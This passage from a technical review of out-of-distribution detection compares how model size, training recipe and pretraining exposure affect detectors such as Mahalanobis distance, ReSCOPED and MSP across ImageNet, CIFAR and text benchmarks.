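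They then built a separate test for each classifier. They averaged its confidence over 150 images from each new class and ranked the classes by that average. They slid a window of 1,000 classes along the ranking to form groups of increasing difficulty, and kept eleven, from the easiest to the hardest. They tested the classifier on 50 other images from each class in these groups.

A large vision transformer, ViT-L/32 with 384-pixel images, came first at every level of difficulty. All the models were close to chance at the hardest level. This is partly by design, because that level contains the thousand new classes on which the classifier being tested is most confident. The classes at each level therefore differ between classifiers, and most classes appeared at every level across the models.

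More accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level, so accuracy is much less useful to a developer choosing a detector from the strongest classifiers.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and differed in only one aspect of training. Such pairs show the effect of pretraining more clearly than unrelated models do. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection, especially at the easier levels. At the harder levels, distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, usually helped more.

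The best vision transformers beat other models with similar numbers of parameters, so size alone did not explain their lead. Other vision transformers trained on similar amounts of data, but with different training recipes, did not have this advantage.

CLIP is further evidence that broad pretraining helps detection. Galil and colleagues gave it only the names of the ID classes, without training it on them. Its best version outperformed 96% of the other models, although it was strong mainly at the easier levels.

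### A classifier with 22 billion parameters

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports one OOD detection test of Google's far larger ViT-22B, with ImageNet as ID and Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million scene photographs, as OOD. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, ViT-22B had an AUROC of 0.88 with MSP, compared with 0.83 for a ViT-L/32.

That is a modest gain for such a difference in size. On ImageNet images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, ViT-22B raised accuracy from 70.1% to 83.7%. The larger model improved more at recognising known classes under covariate shift than at detecting images from other classes, though points of accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable.

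The test probably understates how well detection could work with ViT-22B's features. It uses only MSP, and Fort and colleagues got better results from Mahalanobis distance with every network they tried. The photographs of rooms and streets are also likely to contain objects from ImageNet classes, a problem that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in older test sets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because ViT-22B divides images into patches 14 pixels wide and ViT-L/32 into patches 32 pixels wide.

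In the same paper, the team also tried adding ensemble layers and an output layer that models label noise. These had helped smaller models in earlier work, but they lowered ViT-22B's AUROC to 0.86. One suggested reason is that the team could add the layers only during fine-tuning, not during pretraining.

### Detection without labels or fine-tuning

Except for CLIP, all these models had learned the ID classes from labelled images. This seemed necessary because, in Fort and colleagues' plots, a vision transformer that had only been pretrained separated the known classes well, but a new class did not stand out by its Mahalanobis distance until they fine-tuned the network.

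*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested whether newer backbones still need fine-tuning. The researchers kept every backbone frozen and gave their detectors only unlabelled ID data. They tested 59 pairings of a backbone with a task. The backbones include DINOv3, the successor to Meta's DINOv2, in sizes S, B and L. For text they used BERT, an older language model from Google, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

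Each input becomes one vector *z*. For images, *z* is the network's summary vector for the whole picture. For text, it is the average of the token vectors. Two very different detectors then score the same vector.

#### Mahalanobis distance without classes

The usual Mahalanobis detector needs labels to compute a mean for each class. Barkley and colleagues instead fit one Gaussian to all *N* training vectors:

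$$\mu=\frac1N\sum_i z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top+10^{-4}I$$

$$S(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The small multiple of the identity matrix *I* keeps the inverse stable. The score is essentially the term that Ren and colleagues subtract in their relative Mahalanobis distance, used on its own. It can detect inputs that lie outside the ID data as a whole, but it can miss inputs that fall between known classes.

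#### ReSCOPED

The second detector, ReSCOPED, measures how the density of ID features changes around the input. It adapts an earlier method by the same researchers, SCOPED, which worked directly on images.

First, they train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, on the ID vectors. They add Gaussian noise to the vectors and train the model to remove it. From the trained model they get an estimate of

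$$s(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$$

This is the gradient of the log density. It points in the direction where the density rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness.

For a new input, they then compute the ratio of squared steepness to curvature:

$$T(z)=\frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{\kappa(z)},\qquad \kappa(z)=-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))$$

Calculating the full matrix of derivatives would take a lot of compute, so the method estimates its trace using a random vector. The numerator and denominator of *T* have the same average over the ID distribution. For a standard Gaussian with *d* features, s(z) is −z and κ is *d*, so *T* is ‖z‖²/d. With hundreds of features, *T* is close to 1 for almost every input drawn from that Gaussian.

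Last, ReSCOPED estimates how *T* is distributed over the ID training vectors and gives a high OOD score to any input whose *T* is rare, whether low or high. At the exact centre of the Gaussian, Mahalanobis distance is zero, the most ID-like score possible. *T* is also zero there, but ReSCOPED flags the input because almost no ID vectors lie so close to the centre.

The detectors can also give different results for an input between two known classes. Suppose there are 500 features with variance 1 within each class, and the two classes are centred at −10 and +10 on the first feature. An input at 0 on that feature and ordinary on the others has a Mahalanobis distance of about 499 under a single Gaussian. The average for ID inputs is 500, so it looks ID. Its squared steepness is also about 499, but the dip in density between the classes reduces κ from 500 to 400. *T* is therefore about 1.25,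 roughly four standard deviations above the ID average of 1.

ReSCOPED's noise level determines how much fine detail the density estimate keeps. Barkley and colleagues chose one value on a test of separating house numbers from celebrity faces, and used it everywhere. The choice used OOD data, but a broad range of noise levels gave similar results across the 59 pairings.

Both detectors require little computation. Training ReSCOPED took two minutes on one GPU, and scoring a prompt from Qwen3-4B's features added 5.4 milliseconds. A language model computes these features while processing a prompt, so a system could reject or redirect an unfamiliar request before generating an answer.

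### What happens as the backbone grows

The hardest image tests use the 200 classes of ImageNet-200 as the known classes and SSB-hard and NINCO as the OOD sets. The table also includes tests with CIFAR-10 as the known set and either CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, as the OOD set. All values are AUROCs on frozen DINOv3 backbones.

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis, S | Mahalanobis, B | Mahalanobis, L | ReSCOPED, S | ReSCOPED, B | ReSCOPED, L |
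|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.969 |

On the two ImageNet-200 tests, Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.707 with the small backbone, 0.797 with the medium one and 0.887 with the large one. This is strong evidence for scale, because the detector is simple, uses no labels and stays the same throughout. Barkley and colleagues report only AUROCs for the image tests, so error rates have to be estimated. If the scores were normal with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images would also accept about 81% of OOD images with the small backbone and 47% with the large one.

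The frozen backbones also come close to the earlier fine-tuned networks. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ReSCOPED on a frozen DINOv3-L reached 0.943, compared with 0.955 for Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16. Ren and colleagues reached only 0.672 with an older frozen backbone.

Comparing SCOPED with ReSCOPED also indicates how much the features matter. SCOPED, applied directly to images, scored 0.477 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly worse than chance. ReSCOPED uses the same ratio on DINOv3 features and scored between 0.864 and 0.969.

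Larger models did slightly worse on one of the easy tests. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.997 to 0.983. This means a random house number scores as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image in 17 of 1,000 pairs, up from 3. Barkley and colleagues don't explain the fall. The larger backbones may add features that vary among CIFAR-10 images without separating them from house numbers, as in the example where doubling the number of features lowered the AUROC.

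#### The language tests

CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, and its OOD examples are requests for things the assistant doesn't support. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and its OOD examples come from other text collections.

| Backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
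| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance scores 0.791 with BERT and 0.903 with Qwen3-4B. On SST, BERT scores 0.965 and beats all three Qwen3 models, although it is the oldest of the four backbones. Earlier researchers had trained BERT further on the ID text and on separating that text from an auxiliary dataset. Their best version scored 0.821 on CLINC150, below the frozen Qwen3-4B, and 0.981 on SST, above all four backbones.

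#### Do the detectors converge?

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as backbones improve. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED shrinks from 0.093 with the small backbone to 0.037 with the medium one and 0.005 with the large one. Mahalanobis distance performs better with the small backbone, and ReSCOPED performs better with the medium one. On SST, the gap narrows from 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.002 with the largest.

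The other tests provide little evidence about convergence because the two detectors already performed equally well with the smallest DINOv3 model on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the smallest Qwen3 model on CLINC150. The evidence that the detectors converge as models grow therefore comes mainly from ImageNet-200 and SST, with three model sizes in each case and no error bars.

It also covers only two detectors, neither of which uses labels, and Barkley and colleagues say that other kinds of detector need testing. Even when two scores agree, they may both miss the same inputs. With DINOv3-L, both detectors still fall well short of perfect separation on SSB-hard.

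### How much comes from size alone?

Only some of these comparisons keep the model family fixed. In the table below, ViT-22B's result uses MSP and all the others use Mahalanobis distance.

| Comparison | Test | What changes | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S to L | ImageNet-200, near-OOD average | Size | +0.180 |
| DINOv3-S to L | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Size | +0.106 |
| DINOv3-S to L | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Size | −0.014 |
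| BiT R50x1 to R101x3 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Size | +0.084 |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 4B | CLINC150 | Size | +0.047 |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 4B | SST | Size | +0.012 |
| ViT-L/32 to ViT-22B | ImageNet, Places365 | Size and patch size, probably also pretraining data | +0.05 |
| BERT to Qwen3-4B | CLINC150 | Family and size | +0.112 |
| BERT to Qwen3-4B | SST | Family and size | −0.014 |
| DINOv1-B to DINOv3-B | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Generation, at roughly the same size | +0.229 |

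Within a model family, larger models usually detect better, and the gains are largest on near-OOD images. On CLINC150, Qwen3-4B scores 0.112 points higher than BERT, but not all of this gain can be attributed to size. Replacing BERT with the smallest Qwen3 model adds 0.065 points, and that step changes the architecture and training as well as the size. Moving to larger models within the Qwen3 family adds the other 0.047.

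Detection can change a lot between DINO generations even when the network stays the same size. At size B, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.761 with the first generation, 0.829 with the second and 0.990 with the third on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which contains house numbers. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which contains similar objects, it rose from 0.895 to 0.952 and then fell to 0.923 with the third generation.

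The strongest evidence that larger models help therefore comes from ImageNet-200, where the AUROC rises by 18 points with the same detector and pretraining dataset. Progress may be slower when all thousand ImageNet classes are known. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error shrank only slowly and was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2 model.

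## Do the gains come from size, training method or prior exposure?

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than its number of parameters. Its developers may have trained it on more pretraining images or more labelled ID data, or used a newer training recipe (the loss function, image augmentation, training length and similar choices). Any of these could improve detection, so a comparison that changes several at once can't show which one helped.

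### Size compared with training method

The DINOv3 results on ImageNet-200 are good evidence that size helps, because the pretraining dataset stayed the same. Size made less difference in the other related networks that Li and colleagues tested. The table gives the share of OOD images that MSP accepted at the 95% threshold, so lower is better. DINO is the first generation of Meta's family, trained without labels.

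| Change | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network: ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 83.2% to 77.4% | 71.0% to 66.2% |
| Larger network: ConvNeXt V2-B to V2-L | 70.1% to 69.6% | 53.0% to 55.1% |
| Different training: ResNet-50, labels to DINO | 77.4% to 80.4% | 66.2% to 68.1% |
| Different training: ViT-S/16, labels to DINO | 79.7% to 76.1% | 67.2% to 61.2% |

ResNet-50 has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 and accepted 5 to 6 points fewer OOD images. ConvNeXt V2-L has more than twice as many as V2-B but did no better overall. Replacing labelled training with DINO changed the results by 2 to 6 points, making them worse with ResNet-50 and better with ViT-S/16. In these tests, the training method mattered about as much as doubling the size. Even going from the ViT-B/14 version of DINOv2 to ViT-G/14, which has more than ten times as many parameters, brought a modest gain,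 reducing the share of Textures images accepted from 53.5% to 48.0%.

The ResNet comparison may not isolate the effect of size either, because Li and colleagues list the training data for these networks but not their full training recipes. The recipe alone can change detection performance by more than any difference in the table.

### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the effect of the training recipe directly by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. One used the original recipe, and 15 came from a series on adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to fool it. Another 22 used different image augmentations, 7 used contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, and 10 used modern recipes designed for high accuracy. The last network had random, frozen spatial filters.

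They tested 21 detectors on every network. Seven used the network's outputs, four used last-layer features, seven combined the two, two used features from several layers, and one used gradients. The eight OOD sets were SSB-hard, NINCO, Textures, iNaturalist, another collection of photographs, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images. They tuned detectors with adjustable settings separately for each network, using some OOD images. A developer without such images might see even larger differences between training recipes.

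Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Over the full range it was 0.04, because the two trends nearly cancelled.

The following networks show what lies behind these correlations. Each AUROC is an average over all the detectors and OOD sets.

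| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 0.706 |
| Same series, with no alteration of the images | 75.90% | 0.889 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 0.895 |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 |

The two timm recipes are closely related and gave almost identical accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 9 points. AutoAugment and MixUp differ by more than 5 points at nearly the same accuracy. A correlation of −0.08 is too weak to support a general rule that more accurate classifiers are worse at detection. Some recipes that raise accuracy leave detection intact, while others damage it badly.

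Detection improves with accuracy among the less accurate networks, but most of these were adversarially trained. Adversarial training lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits, so these networks' poor detection may come from the narrower gaps as much as from the lower accuracy.

#### How much can accuracy contribute?

A more accurate network does have one direct advantage. Logit-based scores tend to confuse misclassified ID images with OOD images, so fewer mistakes leave fewer ID images to confuse. If *a* is the accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

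$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for misclassified ID images. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues report typical values of 0.907 and 0.677. If those values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 54.6% to 76.2% would add 5 points of AUROC. Raising it further, to TorchVision 2's 80.9%, would add only 1.1 points, and a small deterioration in the scores could cancel that gain.

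Detectors that use richer features gain less from higher classification accuracy because they mistake fewer misclassified inputs for new ones. For KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training features, the two values are 0.891 and 0.840. For GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at several layers, both are 0.897. For the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the two values were about equal with every detector, so fixing classification errors would barely improve detection.

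These results help explain why accuracy and detection rose together in Galil and colleagues' comparison. They mainly used MSP, which detects much better when the classifier is more accurate, and their classifiers differed in architecture and size as well as training method.

#### What the newer recipes do to the features

Krumpl and colleagues examined four of the networks more closely to find out why some training recipes damage detection. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, so the target might be "60% cat, 40% dog". CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with other measures against overfitting, including label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one.

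The MixUp network's features varied less, had smaller norms and occupied fewer effective dimensions than those from the original recipe. CutMix had a slightly stronger effect. With TorchVision 2, the variance and norms collapsed, and the share of features close to zero rose more than a hundredfold. The largest logits also fell into a narrower range, where ID and OOD images overlapped more. This is plausible because a network often trained on mixed labels is pushed less towards the very large logits that a detector uses to recognise familiar images.

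The table gives the resulting FPR@95 on iNaturalist. ReAct is a detector that clips unusually large features before computing the energy score.

| Recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Krumpl and colleagues ran the tests with OpenOOD's software, which treats OOD as the positive class, so these figures are probably shares of ID images rejected. They can't be compared directly with the figures from Li and colleagues, who report shares of OOD images accepted.

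ReAct was the better detector under the first three recipes but the worse one under the last. In ordinarily trained networks, ID images produce fairly constant average activations, while OOD images produce lower and more variable ones. ReAct relies on this pattern. The newer recipes change it, so ReAct's clipping of activations no longer helps.

The explanation fits, but the evidence comes from four networks, and nobody varied feature compression alone. TorchVision 2 also combines so many changes that we can't attribute its result to any one of them.

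#### Matching the detector to the recipe

AUROC depended more on the pairing of network and detector than on either alone. In an analysis of variance over all the results, the interaction between the two accounted for 21% of the variance, compared with 10% for the network and 7% for the detector. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every detector struggled, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

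SCALE, which rescales the features before scoring, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but its results varied greatly with the training recipe. GRAM ranked second and was much steadier, averaging only 1.7 points below its result on the original network. Several detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, performed at or near their best on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers had tuned these methods to that network, because most benchmarks use it. They recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained with heavy regularisation.

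They also tried four ViT-B/16 networks, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. These classified more accurately than the ResNets but were no better at out-of-distribution detection, and the detectors that reshape features did particularly badly. Four networks are too few to show how training recipes affect transformers in general, but the result points to a possible problem with the scaling studies. If a large model comes with a newer recipe, a familiar detector may get worse even as the features improve, and a comparison that uses only that detector will understate what size contributes.

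### More labelled examples of the same classes

A labelled ID dataset can gain new classes or more images of the classes it already has. Li and colleagues argue that adding more images of the same classes can make detection worse for one popular kind of detector.

Bayesian methods and ensembles don't settle on a single set of weights. They average the predictions of many sets that fit the training data, and in doing so they divide the uncertainty about a label into two parts:

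$$H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\right)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\right]+I(y;\theta)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and θ stands for the weights. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual sets of weights. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much they disagree. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and for one image the first gives "cat" a probability of 99% and the second gives "dog" 99%. Their average is 50% for each label, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each set has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement.

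Many researchers have used this disagreement to detect OOD inputs, because they expect models that agree near the training data to diverge away from it. But the disagreement is about which known label to assign, and it shrinks as more training data narrow the range of plausible weights. With unlimited ID data it would vanish, even though new classes would still exist.

Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. They fixed its features and fitted a new linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation to estimate a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights for that layer, then averaged the predictions over this distribution and used MSP to detect OOD inputs. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier with one set of weights.

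A two-class example shows how this happens. If the difference between the two logits has mean *m* and variance *v* over the plausible weights, the averaged probability is approximately

$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If a known object and a new one both have *m* = 4, an ordinary classifier is 98.2% confident about each. With 100 training images, the variance might be 1 for the known object and 20 for the new one, because the weights are known less precisely in the direction of the new object's features. The averaged confidence is then 96.7% for the known object and 79.3% for the new one, a difference that is easy to detect. If the variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, 10,000 images reduce the two variances to 0.01 and 0.2, and the confidences become nearly equal, at 98.2% and 97.9%.

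The experiment shows that the detector loses its advantage over the ordinary classifier with more ID data, but not that it becomes worse than the classifier or that more ID data harms detection in general. The features are also fixed, so additional data can only affect the last layer. Training a whole network on more data changes the features too, and more varied images or finer classes could add distinctions that help detection. Even with fixed features, Mahalanobis distance should benefit from more data because it needs accurate estimates of the means and covariance.

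The variance also shrinks only in directions where the ID features vary. If a new object activates a feature that is always zero on ID images, no amount of ID data will determine the weight on that feature, so the uncertainty will remain. Li and colleagues extend their conclusion to deep ensembles, but their experiment did not test them and used only one network and three classes. Their conceptual argument, that even perfect knowledge of the weights would not show whether an image comes from a known class, is stronger than the experiment.

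### Classes the network has met before

Li and colleagues also compared 54 pretrained networks, covering nine kinds of architecture, by plotting the AUROC of MSP against accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Some of the networks had trained only on ImageNet-1K. Others had trained on ImageNet-1K after first training on ImageNet-21K or a subset of it, a billion Instagram images, or image-text pairs from the web. One group of these had trained on image-text pairs, then ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K.

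At low and medium accuracies, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more and the pretraining data mattered more. The best vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, and their AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy barely changed.

The ImageNet-OOD classes aren't in ImageNet-1K, but they come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already been trained on them during pretraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on similar examples "softens the misspecification" and leads to strong detection. Their comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from exposure to those classes and how much from the general variety of ImageNet-21K. A clean test would pretrain two copies of the same network on equal amounts of data, with the OOD classes left out of one dataset.

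The same difficulty affects Galil and colleagues' evidence for pretraining on ImageNet-21K, because their OOD classes came from that dataset too.

#### Familiar classes can also be harder to detect

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that whether prior exposure inflates a detector's score depends on how the network learned from its pretraining data. They define familiar OOD data as inputs that resemble the pretraining data in appearance and class but belong to none of the task's known classes.

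All their backbones had trained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some without. They froze each backbone and fitted only a linear classifier for a new task, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For familiar OOD data they used ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, with images from the test and validation sets, so the backbones had trained on these classes but not on these images. For unfamiliar data they used collections of low-resolution images, including CIFAR-100.

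The table gives results for MSP with CIFAR-10 as ID. BYOL, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO are all ways of pretraining without labels.

| Backbone and pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (unfamiliar) | AUROC, ImageNet-30 (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 90.7% | 0.883 | 0.958 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 92.2% | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 0.848 | 0.694 |
| ViT-S, labels | 92.5% | 0.907 | 0.982 |
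| ViT-S, iBOT | 93.8% | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 92.3% | 0.861 | 0.800 |

The label-free networks trailed the labelled ones by 2 to 5 points on the unfamiliar images. The gap was 10 to 26 points on the familiar images, even where the label-free networks classified CIFAR-10 better. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the gap was even wider for the transformers. The labelled ViT-S detected ImageNet-30 with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.566 for the DINO version. The MoCo v2 network scored 0.492, slightly worse than chance.

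Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the familiar classes lie in feature space. Training with labels pulls images of the same class together, so a class that the new task doesn't use stays in a compact cluster, usually outside the regions that the linear classifier confidently assigns to known classes. Training without labels gives each image more distinctive features, which scatters images of the unused class and puts some of them inside those regions.

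Suppose the linear classifier is confident whenever its score is below −3 or above +3. If an unused class has scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, almost none of its images get a confident label. If the standard deviation is 4, about 45% do. Compactness helps only when the cluster lies between the two thresholds. If a compact cluster were centred at +5, nearly all its images would get confident labels, like the dogs that LeNet-5 classified as trucks.

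Better detectors reduce the problem but don't always remove it. DICE, which uses only the most important weights of the last layer, detected ImageNet-30 against CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.997 on the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. On a network pretrained with SwAV, another label-free method, DICE reached 0.986 and MSP 0.811. On the MoCo v2 network, DICE reached 0.868. Miyai and colleagues propose ignoring the task's classifier and measuring distances, such as KNN distance, in the pretrained features. They report that this works across pretraining methods. They also find that CLIP is vulnerable to familiar OOD data when a detector depends on the classifier.

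Two features of the design limit the conclusion. The ImageNet images are much sharper than the enlarged CIFAR images, so the OOD sets differ in sharpness as well as familiarity. Sharper images should be easier to tell from CIFAR-10, though, which makes the label-free networks' failures on ImageNet-30 more surprising. The supervised backbones also used recent training recipes, which can affect detection by themselves, as Krumpl and colleagues show.

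#### What this means for the DINO results

Meta's published descriptions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 list the full ImageNet collection among the pretraining data. Both families were therefore very probably trained, without labels, on the source of ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard. This exposure alone doesn't explain the gains that Barkley and colleagues measured with larger DINOv3 models, because all three sizes belong to a family with the same pretraining data. But a larger network may also retain more about the classes in that data, so part of the gain on SSB-hard could come from better knowledge of those classes, which would not help with a class missing from the pretraining data.

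Barkley and colleagues scored the frozen features directly, without a classifier for the known classes. Miyai and colleagues recommend using a network trained without labels this way if the OOD classes are familiar from its training data. The results are therefore good evidence that larger networks can separate such classes, but weaker evidence about classes absent from the training data.

### New to the task or new to the network?

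For the operator of a cat and dog classifier, an airplane is OOD even if the backbone has seen airplanes before, because the system isn't meant to handle them. If pretraining included thousands of airplane images, the system is better prepared, and using that knowledge is legitimate.

Pretraining also differs from deliberate training on outliers, in which a developer labels certain images as OOD. Pretraining on airplanes, cats and dogs gives a backbone no information about which of them a later task will include. The same airplane photograph could be ID for an airport's system and OOD for a veterinary clinic's.

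A benchmark built from familiar classes is therefore a reasonable test if the deployed system will mostly meet familiar things. Its results can't show how a detector will handle a product that didn't exist when the backbone was trained, a rare disease or an image from an unusual scientific instrument. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 20% of inputs from familiar new classes and 60% from unfamiliar ones. If nine in ten OOD inputs are familiar, it accepts 24% overall. If half are, it accepts 40%, although its score on a benchmark of familiar classes is the same in both cases.

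A developer who can't estimate that mixture needs separate results for the two groups. Those are hard to get with web-scale pretraining, because the developer has to show that a class was absent from billions of images. Recently created objects and private collections are better candidates for the unfamiliar group than public benchmarks, which may already be in the pretraining data.

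## What do the largest models still miss?

Large pretrained networks have probably been trained on images from many of the classes that benchmarks treat as new, yet they still accept a large share of those benchmark images as in-distribution. To find out why, Li and colleagues compared twelve networks with different sizes and pretraining, using ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset. The networks ranged in size from a ResNet-18 trained only on ImageNet-1K to ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 model trained without labels on 142 million images.

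For each network, they took the highest AUROC among six ordinary detectors: plain and relative Mahalanobis distance, MSP, maximum logit, energy, and a hybrid detector called ViM. They compared it with the AUROCs of the linear oracle, which learns from OOD features, and of Mahalanobis distance on principal components chosen using OOD data.

On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error shrank very slowly with scale and was still over 5% with ViT-G/14 (an AUROC below 0.95). If the scores were normal with equal spread, an oracle with an AUROC of 0.95 would still accept about 25% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle on every network, and the gap was still large with ViT-G/14. Choosing the components with OOD data closed much of that gap, so the largest network's features contain a lot of information that ordinary detectors don't use.

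The table gives the share of OOD images that two logit-based scores accepted at the 95% threshold.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
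| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

With MSP, the share of ImageNet-OOD images accepted fell from 77.4% for ResNet-50 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14. With the maximum logit, it fell from 80.4% to 44.8%, so ViT-G/14 still accepted nearly half of the new images with the better of the two scores.

### A test set made from ImageNet's own mistakes

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder test by collecting OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which nearly every benchmark of this kind uses as its ID data.

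Such images exist because of how ImageNet's builders labelled the dataset. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the builders gathered pictures from the web under a proposed label and asked crowd workers only to confirm that the named object was there. The workers saw no alternative labels. A photograph of a tayra, a relative of the weasel, could therefore enter the dataset as "weasel".

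*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Most of the mislabelled images showed another known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from the 2,597 images that this relabelling had not assigned to any known class, of which 474 were marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class and 2,123 as uncertain.

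Two annotators then examined every candidate independently. They could consult a description written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes an image-text model ranked closest to the picture, and the classes people often confuse with the original label. An image counted as OOD only if no object from a known class was visible anywhere and its subject had a specific name outside the thousand classes. When the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept the image only if all three agreed.

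The team excluded 962 candidates that showed a known class and 980 that were ambiguous, leaving 655 images covering 522 concepts. In 358 of these, the object is a close relative of its original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". In the other 297, the resemblance is looser, as with a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

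### Thirty classifiers with 21 detectors each

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers, with 5.3 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on these images. For ID data, they used the 48,365 validation images left after removing the OOD and ambiguous ones. They ran the same 21 detectors on every classifier and reported the best result. The table shows eight of the classifiers.

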